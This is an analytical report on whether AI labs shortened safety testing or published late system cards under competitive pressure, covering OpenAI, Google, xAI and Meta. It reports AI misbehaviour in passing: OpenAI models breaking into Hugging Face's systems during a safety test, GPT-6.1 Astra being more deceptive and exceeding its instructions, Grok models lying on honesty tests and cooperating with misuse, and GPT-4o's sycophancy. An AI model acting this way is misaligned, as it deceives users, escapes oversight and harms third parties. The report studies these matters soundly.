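If ZDNET borrowed the phrase, a financial writer's remark about the market became an insider's explanation in three days. Or the Financial Times may have mentioned DeepSeek in its article, and both writers took it from there. Either way, someone who read only ZDNET or TechBriefly would probably conclude that OpenAI had cut its safety tests because of China.

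That conclusion would have seemed reasonable in April 2025, since Altman had responded to DeepSeek's success that January by promising to bring some releases forward. But "open-weight models from competitors" also describes Meta's Llama models, so even ZDNET's explanation could cover an American rival, although its only example is Chinese. DeepSeek also became a prominent competitor only in January 2025, so it can't explain why GPT-4o got a week of testing in May 2024. It could at most have given OpenAI another reason to keep testing short.

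The Financial Times most likely named Meta, Google and xAI. The Decoder, City AM and The Digital Speaker all list these three companies, and The Digital Speaker adds DeepSeek. Writers working separately would be unlikely to choose the same three unless the Financial Times article had listed them.

The retellings leave unclear whether the newspaper's sources or its reporter named those companies. The Decoder attributes the names to the sources, but City AM gives them without attribution. The sources might have spoken only of competitive pressure, and the reporter might have added the examples. ZDNET describes the eight people as staff or testers, which would make them insiders. The financial news article calls them only people "familiar with the matter", so under the rules here the reporter would be the speaker. Anyone with a subscription could check both points.

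Windows Central's version also quotes a tester who gives a different explanation, "more demand" for the technology. Customer demand is neither a rival nor quite an internal cause, but it is closer to the latter because it matters to a lab that wants to sell more. A tester may well see that the company is eager to ship without knowing which competitor its executives have in mind.

The o3 case also shows a weakness in the rule of using the fullest retelling in place of a paywalled original. ZDNET's retelling is among the fullest, but relying on it alone would add a Chinese company to the count and omit three American ones. Comparing several retellings and keeping only what they share is safer. On that basis, the o3 case counts as one where domestic rivals are blamed, with a note that the classification relies on retellings and that the speaker's identity is uncertain.

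### OpenAI's own "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and on December 1 Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red". The Information, which broke the story, reported that Altman wanted to put more resources into ChatGPT as pressure from Google and other AI companies grew (Fortune, 2025). "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Altman had called for a "surge" of work on the chatbot.

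The Wall Street Journal also saw the memo. Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert* quotes the newspaper's list of the improvements Altman wanted: more personalization, greater speed and reliability, and answers to a wider range of questions. A later Journal article reprinted by the Indian newspaper Mint, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), reported that Altman wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks.

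Google almost certainly prompted the code red, but that doesn't necessarily mean it caused a hurried release. A code red is an instruction about what staff should work on, and it doesn't necessarily shorten any tests. This one delayed several products, including advertising and AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before and used them when it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic".

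The memo raised a different safety concern because Altman told staff in it to make "better use of user signals", such as one-click feedback on answers. Schechner and colleagues wrote that an earlier shift toward this kind of data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Altman believed that OpenAI had since dealt with the worst of the problem. If he was wrong, the harm would have come from how OpenAI trained the model, and longer testing would have helped only if testers had looked for sycophancy.

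### Whether Google set the date for GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported the previous week that OpenAI originally planned to launch it later in December, but that "pressure from competitors has moved the release forward", according to an extract in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. The report gave the new date as December 9 and described the model as OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3.

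The Verge blamed unnamed "competitors" for the change of date and mentioned Google's Gemini 3 only in nearby sentences. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* connected the two more firmly, saying the accelerated release "aims to close the performance gap" that Gemini 3 had opened. TMTPost was probably right about OpenAI's aim, but it replaced unnamed competitors with a specific one, as coverage of o3 did with DeepSeek.

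According to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, the Journal reported more specifically that OpenAI was racing to respond to Google, which makes Google a stated cause. Keegan adds that Altman seemed worried that if ChatGPT fell out of favor, OpenAI might not earn enough to pay for the $1.4 trillion worth of deals it had signed. This worry helps explain why losing users to Google mattered so much, but Keegan links it to Altman's decision to concentrate on ChatGPT, not to the release date.

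OpenAI denied that competition from Google had determined GPT-5.2's release date. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", according to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025). She said the company had been building the model "for many months". OpenAI executives said customers had been trying it for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo. They told reporters that OpenAI develops several releases at once and that it would be wrong to see this one as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

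Most of this is compatible with The Verge's account, which also said the model was ready. A company can work on a model for months, finish it and then bring its launch forward by a week or two because a competitor has pulled ahead. Simo and The Verge disagree only about why the model came out that week. The Verge's sources predicted the launch to within two days, which suggests they knew OpenAI's schedule, and the company had an obvious reason not to look rattled. Competition probably did move the date, though not by much. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) also quotes Altman on not letting any competitor "get oxygen", which fits a habit of answering rivals quickly but isn't specific to this release date.

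### More time to improve the model

Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.2 so that the company would have "more time to improve it", according to a repost of a TechCrunch article, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. Safety teams had asked for more time with GPT-4o and didn't get it, but the request about GPT-5.2 may not have been for safety testing. The employees might have wanted to make the model faster or better at writing code, which would be ordinary aims during a push to win back users.

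The request could have included safety work, since "improve" could also mean making a model refuse more harmful requests. But the accounts of the code red and the launch contain no complaint that OpenAI cut its safety tests short, so GPT-5.2 counts as a fast launch rather than a case of shortened testing.

Only some of the objections to o1's launch were about safety. Engineers at most software companies want more time before a launch, so a reader who treats every request for delay as a safety warning will count many more rushed tests than the sources describe.

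OpenAI's safety tests showed GPT-5.2 improving on "pretty much every dimension", including self-harm and users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, and Simo said the company releases models only when it is "confident that the safety protocols have been followed". These results don't show how long testers had the model. The "several weeks" that executives mentioned refers to trials by customers such as Notion, Shopify and Zoom, who were testing the model for use in their businesses, not looking for ways it could cause a disaster.

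### Testing time in 2026

Complaints about short testing windows had spread by the summer of 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some evaluators said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The sources for the o3 article had compared days of testing with months, not weeks. If weeks had become normal by 2026, a lab could give testers much less time than GPT-4's testers had and still appear to follow its usual practice.

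Axios doesn't say which labs these testers meant, so its report isn't evidence against GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or any other particular model. It says the squeeze on testing comes "just as" American AI companies race to get new models to market, which links the two in time but doesn't quite blame competition. It also doesn't name any company as the rival that made another one hurry.

The number of days also doesn't measure how much testing was possible. Axios reported that researchers often share one access point to a model and quickly reach its usage limits. A group that can send only a limited number of requests over two weeks may learn less than one with unlimited use for four days.

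Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a different explanation for the short windows. Chan said that companies voluntarily let outsiders test their unreleased models, so "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought short windows, limited access and expensive tests all seemed to follow from this. This explains why evaluators can do so little about short windows, since a lab can stop inviting a group it finds too demanding. Chan named no competitor, though, and didn't really explain why labs are in a hurry. If Chan is right, a legal right of access would help testers whether the lab's rival was American or Chinese.

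Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, thought the timing of the tests was also wrong. He argued that a sufficiently capable and badly behaved model could do harm during training or testing, before its public release. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. The testing window before public release still matters for dangers such as a user getting help with a weapon, but it comes too late to protect anyone from a model that escapes its test.

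### The launches OpenAI put off

OpenAI slowed down twice in the following months. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, it paused GPT-6 Astra around the beginning of August because the model had triggered its safety protocols, and released it in early September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and sections on whether the model deceives users and obeys restrictions.

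According to the headline on Fadilpašić's article, OpenAI released Astra anyway "because it took 'years of research and big bets'". The phrase concerns why OpenAI released the model at all after warning about its hacking ability. It doesn't explain the date, so it isn't evidence of an internal cause for a rushed release. The pause doesn't prove that testers had plenty of time either, since a company can stop work for a month without giving outside testers the model.

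At the end of September, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In May 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had kept GPT-4o's launch date and prepared an older version in case the tests went badly.

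Rivals' progress evidently didn't determine when OpenAI would release GPT-6.1. OpenAI gave up the launch even though it still had strong competitors and its own safety rules had, since April 2025, allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This counts against the view that competition leaves a lab no choice, which people often use to defend a rushed release.

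The explanation comes from the company, however, and outsiders have few ways to check it. Jackson gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but objected that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, also welcomed the decision and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

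The comparison with brakes also suggests why this decision may have been easier than the one about GPT-4o. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its actions is both dangerous and a poor product, especially for businesses that want to give it access to their files and accounts. OpenAI had little to gain by beating a competitor to market with it, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been expensive. The dangers that GPT-4o's testers were looking for, such as help with biological weapons, would hardly have bothered ordinary customers. A lab under pressure from a rival is more likely to cut short tests for that kind of danger, because a failure would lose it few sales.

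## Late and missing safety reports at Google and xAI

The complaints about GPT-4o and o3 came from people who had tested the models, while those about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, both from 2025, came from outsiders who noticed that there was no system card. These outsiders couldn't see how long anyone had tested either model, and most didn't try to explain why the company had hurried. Those who did blamed competition in general, and none blamed a Chinese company.

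### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. It called the release "Experimental", but people could use the model immediately through Google AI Studio or a $20-a-month Gemini subscription (Waters, 2025, *Google Introduces Its Most Advanced AI Model Yet*). Under the rule used here, the release date is therefore in March.

On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still hadn't published it a week later, apparently breaking promises it had made to the White House and in Seoul.

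Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, called it "meager" and complained that it left out important results, such as whether red-teamers had tricked the model into giving instructions for bioweapons (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

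Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 models became generally available. It also promised reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on May 9, its new introduction repeated the promise of a technical report but not the promise of reports on dangerous capabilities.

The longer report came out in late June, about three months after the model's public release. According to the blog post *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, Google's documentation by then described automated red-teaming with Gemini models, which Google said had found important new problems. The post called the model's accuracy on everyday harms "remarkably poor in both directions" by Google's own measures. People who had used the model since March would have benefited from knowing that earlier.

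### Why Google's report was late

Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in April that Google hadn't published a model card because it considered the release experimental. Doshi also said that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the AI industry, but didn't name a competitor or give this as the reason for the missing card. This report therefore lists the missing card under "no cause given", because calling a release experimental doesn't explain why anyone hurried.

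It isn't a good excuse for the missing card either. If Google finished its tests before the launch, as its spokesperson said, it could have published at least a summary of the results while paying customers were using the model.

Bankston, an outside critic, gave a cause more directly, telling Nolan and Kahn that if the companies couldn't keep even their basic promises on transparency, they were "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush to dominate the field". Bankston didn't name a competitor, and inferred the rush from the missing card without claiming to know anything about Google's schedule. After the card came out, Bankston described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", again without naming a competitor.

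Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, also blamed competition without naming a competitor. She said companies felt more pressure than before to be faster and to be first, and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Nolan and Kahn themselves wrote that a "growing rivalry between Big Tech companies" may be leading some of them to retreat from their commitments. Because they wrote "may", this report counts their statement only as placing the two facts side by side, not as saying that one caused the other.

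The same sentence also lists "recent political changes" as a possible reason. The Trump administration had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI and said it would regulate more lightly. This explanation fits none of the five classes, because a government that stops asking for safety reports is neither a competitor nor a reason inside the lab. But it explains a late report at least as plausibly as pressure from a rival does. Competition can easily explain Google's March launch, but it is a weaker explanation for why a company of Google's size took three more weeks to publish a six-page report.

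### The letter from British lawmakers

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The activist group PauseAI published the letter, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The lawmakers also criticized the model card for giving no real detail about outside evaluations, and Google for refusing to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

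The passages Nolan quotes from the letter contain no reason for Google's delay. Lord Browne of Ladyton, one of the signatories, warned that companies treating their commitments as optional could lead to "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI". That race is a possible result of Google's behavior rather than the reason for it, so the letter is classified under "no cause given".

The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule. They also wanted Google to name the outside testers for each release and give exact testing timelines. The timelines would be especially useful because outsiders could then measure the testing window without relying on an anonymous employee.

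Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". This answered one question Google had avoided in April. But Google didn't say in the quoted statement when AISI got the model or how long it had, so AISI could have tested it before or after the launch.

### Grok 4

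xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a system card. An earlier version of Grok had just caused a scandal by praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked xAI whether a card existed or would come out, and got no answer.

The best-known critics worked for xAI's competitors. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Barak admitted he had been reluctant to post about Grok's safety while working at a competitor, but said "it's not about competition". Al-Sibai quotes both at length in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible”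 Grok Scandal*.

Their employers stood to gain if business customers decided that Grok was unsafe, so it makes sense to discount their suspicions. But anyone could check that the card was missing, and Willison (2025), a software developer who doesn't work for a rival lab, pointed it out within days of the launch.

Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" but said they at least did something to assess safety before a release and wrote down what they found, while "xAI does not". The claim about xAI went further than the evidence allowed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. As an adviser, he was in a better position to know than Marks but also had an interest in defending the company.

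Grok 4's behavior after the launch is better evidence that xAI had tested it poorly. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk had said. xAI said it investigated these problems and changed the model's instructions after the release. A tester could have found both with a few ordinary questions. Still, a lab can test carefully whether a model helps with bioweapons and neglect to test for embarrassing answers like these, so the examples don't refute Hendrycks.

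xAI did eventually publish a card. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, links to one for Grok 4 with August 20 in its file name, about six weeks after the launch. Coverage from July that says xAI skipped the report entirely is therefore out of date.

None of these critics said why xAI released Grok 4 when it did, so this case is classed as "no cause given". Barak mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but only to compare its safety practices with xAI's.

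### Grok's cards in 2026

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated April 7, when the model was already available in the company's web and mobile apps. The card doesn't state how long it had been available, but it does include useful safety results. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases on a test of honesty under pressure, down from 43% for Grok 4. But when xAI's auditors gave it instructions that encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice as often as Grok 4.

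Outside evaluators tested an "early snapshot" of Grok 4.20 for refusals, deception and scheming. The card omits their names and how many days they had, two of the details the British lawmakers had asked Google to disclose.

xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the model had no model card, system card or safety benchmarks. Osmani, a software engineer, praised the model's engineering and asked the company to publish its safeguards.

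SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) does exist, but it is dated July 14, six days after the launch. It reports a score of 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 54% for Grok 4.20, although SpaceXAI may have run the test differently. SpaceXAI considers the result below its threshold for concern. Even so, outsiders need this sort of information when a model comes out.

SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) seems to have been ready sooner, because its file name includes the launch date. If the company published both documents on the dates they carry, it described its training data on time but was late in describing its safety tests.

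Park mentions rivals but doesn't say that competition made SpaceXAI leave out the card. Park reports that the public launch fell on the same day as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the article's subheading describes SpaceXAI as having become a competitor of Google and Anthropic, followed by "No safety documentation included." Under this report's rules, that counts as a domestic rival, but only at the level of facts placed side by side. Park's explanation is that the company was "betting that price wins over transparency", which concerns what customers will accept and doesn't explain a hurry.

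Forkast, which published Park's article, complained of the "continued absence of a formal model card" for the next model, Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, the day of the launch. The date doesn't prove when the card went online, and the writer may have looked before it was posted. Anyone counting missing cards should check again a few weeks later, because news articles about them often aren't updated.

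A model card published promptly can still contain errors. Five days after launching Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI corrected the card's results on several tests, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty. The company had described its "widest-ever suite of pre-deployment testing" in *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), without saying how long the testing took.

Grok 4.7 followed on September 21. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) claims the model is the strongest the company has tested at refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around its safeguards. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers to an official model card with safeguard evaluations.

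SpaceXAI hadn't fully released Grok 4.8 by early December. Musk said on November 10 that the model was still in training and that rewriting the company's software was one reason for the delay (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). At the end of November, it was reportedly in beta testing with no release date (Big Hat Group, *xAI Weekly*, 2026). It was then rumored to be coming out on December 9, based on a faint "9" in a teaser image (Schock, *Grok 4.8*, 2026).

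It is too early to call a Grok 4.8 model card late, though that may depend on what counts as a release. Schock reports that in mid-November Musk described a "soft" rollout to some users of Grok Bot, the company's AI agent. If ordinary customers have been using the model since then, the public has had it for weeks under another label, as with Google's "experimental" Gemini. The delay also shows that SpaceXAI doesn't always rush when it is behind. Musk admitted that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and still let the original launch window pass, though for engineering reasons rather than for more safety testing.

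### OpenAI's missing reports

OpenAI had similar gaps in early 2025. It first released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks before publishing the tool's system card. Nolan and Kahn give no reason for the delay and don't blame anyone for it.

OpenAI did give a reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1, which it released that April. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan noted that GPT-4o's safety evaluation had found certain risks, which OpenAI judged to be below the level that would block a release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1's risks exceeded that level.

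OpenAI's argument is reasonable if a report is meant to warn the public about new dangers, since a weaker model probably adds few. It is less convincing if a report is meant to let outsiders check the lab's judgment, because the lab would then be deciding which models they may check. OpenAI explained why it thought no report was necessary, but it didn't say that it had run out of time or that a competitor was close behind, so GPT-4.1 also goes under "no cause given".

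### From a missing report to a missing test

A lab whose model card is late may not have finished its tests, may have finished them without publishing the results, or may have run none. Bankston considered the first two explanations for Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card. Google might have released the model before it finished testing and still not have finished three weeks later, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model.

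For Gemini, the second explanation fits better. Google said on April 2 that it had tested the model before the launch. The full report would wait for general availability, according to the model's card, and it came out in June. Google also says it does safety testing and "adversarial red teaming" before releasing its models, even when its reports leave this out, according to Dataconomy. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Google, and a company that had fallen behind on its tests would have good reason to say the same.

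Grok 4 is harder to judge. xAI probably ran some tests for dangerous capabilities, since Hendrycks denied that it had run none. But the August card doesn't show whether xAI ran them before the launch, because six weeks is long enough to start from nothing. The Grok 4.5 card came only six days after the release and covers dozens of tests, so SpaceXAI had probably done much of the work before the release and hadn't finished writing it up.

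Late safety reports and compressed testing can also occur separately, so a late system card is not a reliable sign that testing was compressed. OpenAI published o3's card on time, although testers complained that they had been given only days. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card late, but no tester is known to have asked for more time.

The table lists the releases whose card was late, missing or reported missing. The last column gives the competitors that the accounts blame for the missing report or the speed of the launch.

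| Release | Public could use it | First safety report | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | April 16, 2025 | Unnamed competition (stated, for the fast launch; side by side, for the missing report) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | None |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None |
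| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | Domestic rival (side by side) |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | None |

No source who was there, and no critic, has blamed OpenAI or China for Google's haste, so the last column has gaps. Either explanation would sound plausible, because OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, the day Google's card came out, and DeepSeek had shaken the industry three months earlier.

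### What changed afterward

Bankston had called on lawmakers to write "clear transparency requirements that the companies can't shirk". California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their risk summaries no later than a model's release, though the law wasn't necessarily a response to these cases. According to Longterm Wiki, xAI published its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework to comply with SB 53.

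Publishing a card six days late may therefore break the law as well as a promise. If the law covers Grok 4.5 and SpaceXAI had published nothing equivalent by July 8, the company was probably in breach. It could still argue that it had published the required summaries elsewhere.

The federal government has also started to affect the timing of some releases. In the summer of 2026, it asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess the model's capabilities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*. Unlike a rule about system cards, such a request can allow more time for testing before a public release.

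OpenAI now publishes system cards for at least some models that aren't its most capable. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a quick-answer version of GPT-5.5 and includes results on disallowed content, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and conversations about mental health. By the argument it used for GPT-4.1, OpenAI might not have published this card.

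## Whether Chinese models were blamed for faster releases

Chinese models have worried American labs since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. But a lab can release a model early without testing it less, so a source blames a Chinese model for compressed testing only if it names the model, says that a lab moved up a release because of it, and says that the lab tested less as a result. The closest case is OpenAI's deep research tool, but the evidence that R1 hurried its release is a blogger's suspicion, and the main complaint was about a missing system card.

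### What Altman promised after R1

DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025), and DeepSeek's claim to have matched American models more cheaply caused some technology and energy stocks to fall sharply. On January 27, Altman praised R1 on X and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models. He added that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that "we will pull up some releases", according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* also quotes his next sentence, "But mostly we are excited to continue to execute on our research roadmap".

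Executives rarely admit that a rival has changed their schedule. Sundar Pichai didn't credit ChatGPT with hurrying Google in 2023, and OpenAI later denied that Google had determined the date of GPT-5.2. Altman's post is therefore unusually good evidence that a Chinese model affected an American lab's plans. It contains no word like "because", so under the rules used here it only mentions R1 and the faster releases together, though few readers would doubt the connection. Altman also had a reason to exaggerate. Investors were wondering whether American labs had lost their lead, so suggesting that more was coming soon helped OpenAI whether or not any date moved.

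Altman didn't say which releases OpenAI would move, and the post doesn't mention testing. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31. It launched deep research on February 2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*. AIwire's *OpenAI’s New Research-Focused AI Agent and Altman’s Open Source Revelation* (2025) linked deep research to the promise by noting that the tool came out "just days after" Altman made it.

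OpenAI probably could not have built either product in those few days, so at most R1's release led the company to launch something nearly finished a little sooner. BGR guessed that Altman meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. A launch calendar from early January would show whether OpenAI moved any of these dates.

### Deep research and its missing system card

OpenAI first offered deep research to people who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, and it published no system card at the time. *We're in Deep Research*, a blog post written soon after the launch, gives the blogger's impression that OpenAI had "rushed out" the tool "due to r1 to ensure that the conversation and vibe shifted". The post calls this "completely unstated and not at all confirmed", so it shows only an outside critic tentatively linking the fast launch to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

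Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted the lack of a system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". OpenAI had written that it would be "conducting even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks, and Brundage asked whether this meant the company had run automated tests but hadn't started red-teaming.

OpenAI told the blogger that it had rigorously tested the early version of o3 inside deep research and rated it a "medium" risk. It said it had also tested the added risks of web browsing. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 25, 2025) repeats that this work came before the Pro launch. The blogger accepted that o3 had gone through the tests and the internal committees, but still thought OpenAI had released it "well before it was ready".

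The dispute was mostly about disclosure. OpenAI said it owed the public a system card only when it offered the tool to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. The blogger replied that anyone could already get access by paying $200. If a release begins when the public can first use a model, the card was 23 days late. But if OpenAI really followed its own rule, the card would have been late even without DeepSeek.

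The blogger's one complaint about the tests themselves was that OpenAI seemed not to have used deep research when it evaluated o3-mini, although it released the tool two days later. This is a real gap, because a model that can search the web for half an hour may give more dangerous help than the same model working from memory. A hurried schedule could have caused the gap, but OpenAI might have left the tool out even with another month.

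*Agents Go Deep* mentions that Google, an American rival of OpenAI, had launched a similar tool under the same name in December 2024. A wish to catch up with Google would explain OpenAI's early February launch about as well as R1 does.

R1 also affected OpenAI's thinking about open models. Days after it appeared, Altman said the company was on the wrong side of history and needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). If DeepSeek pushed OpenAI toward releasing gpt-oss, it led to a model whose safety tests underwent several weeks of outside review.

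### Meta and Llama 4

Meta had even more reason to worry, because it also gave away its models' weights. Late in 2024, DeepSeek released models that built on Meta's Llama but were more advanced and took fewer resources to create, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*. An anonymous post on Teamblind, a forum for employees of large technology companies, claimed that one of these models had already beaten the unreleased Llama 4 on benchmarks and that Meta's engineers were working frantically to adopt DeepSeek's technology, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek puts pressure on Meta with open source AI models*.

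In January 2025, Meta assembled four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek, according to a report by The Information cited in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Two groups were to find out how DeepSeek had cut its costs, one was to investigate its training data, and one was to look for ways to redesign Llama, according to Neowin's *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals*. None of these assignments concerned release dates or safety tests. Meta said it regularly evaluated all competing models.

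Siegler's *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake* quotes a CNBC report in which people familiar with the matter said that DeepSeek's R1 had caught Meta off guard and led it to reconsider Llama's architecture. Meta then switched to a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The sources said it did so partly because of DeepSeek's innovations and partly because it hoped to pull ahead of OpenAI. They cited DeepSeek as a reason for changing the design, not for releasing the model faster.

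Changing the design probably didn't make Llama 4 come out sooner. In early April, The Information reported that Meta had delayed the release at least twice, partly because the model did worse than Meta had hoped on reasoning and math. Meta also worried that it was less capable than OpenAI's models in spoken conversation.

Meta then released two versions on Saturday, April 5. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* points to a change in Meta's code as a sign that the company had planned to release them on Monday. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the unusual day by saying "that's when it was ready".

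Moving the Llama 4 launch up by two days after repeated delays wasn't much of a rush, but testing could still have been cut short. If executives refuse to postpone a launch again, every week that engineers spend on a redesign leaves testers with a week less. DeepSeek could therefore have both delayed Llama 4 and shortened its testing. This is the strongest argument for blaming DeepSeek, but supporting it would require evidence of how long Meta's testers had the model.

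Most of those who thought Meta had rushed Llama 4 were outsiders judging the released models. After developers examined the models, The Information wrote that Meta "may have rushed the release". In *Llama 4*, Interconnects asked whether Meta had panicked, but also criticized it for taking too long to ship. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* attributes the troubled launch to growing pressure on all the leading labs, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek as threats to Meta. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* describes DeepSeek as part of the "backdrop". Fortune (2025) mentioned a "perceived rushed release" and Meta's failure to keep pace with DeepSeek in the same sentence, but did not say that one had caused the other.

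These complaints were mainly about quality and honesty. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and the public couldn't use that version. A few outsiders also criticized the model's safety. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* reports that the red-teaming company Virtue AI found "noticeable weaknesses" after the release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Meta's account of its cyberattack tests had minimal detail and no quantitative results. Meta may still have run those tests properly but described them badly.

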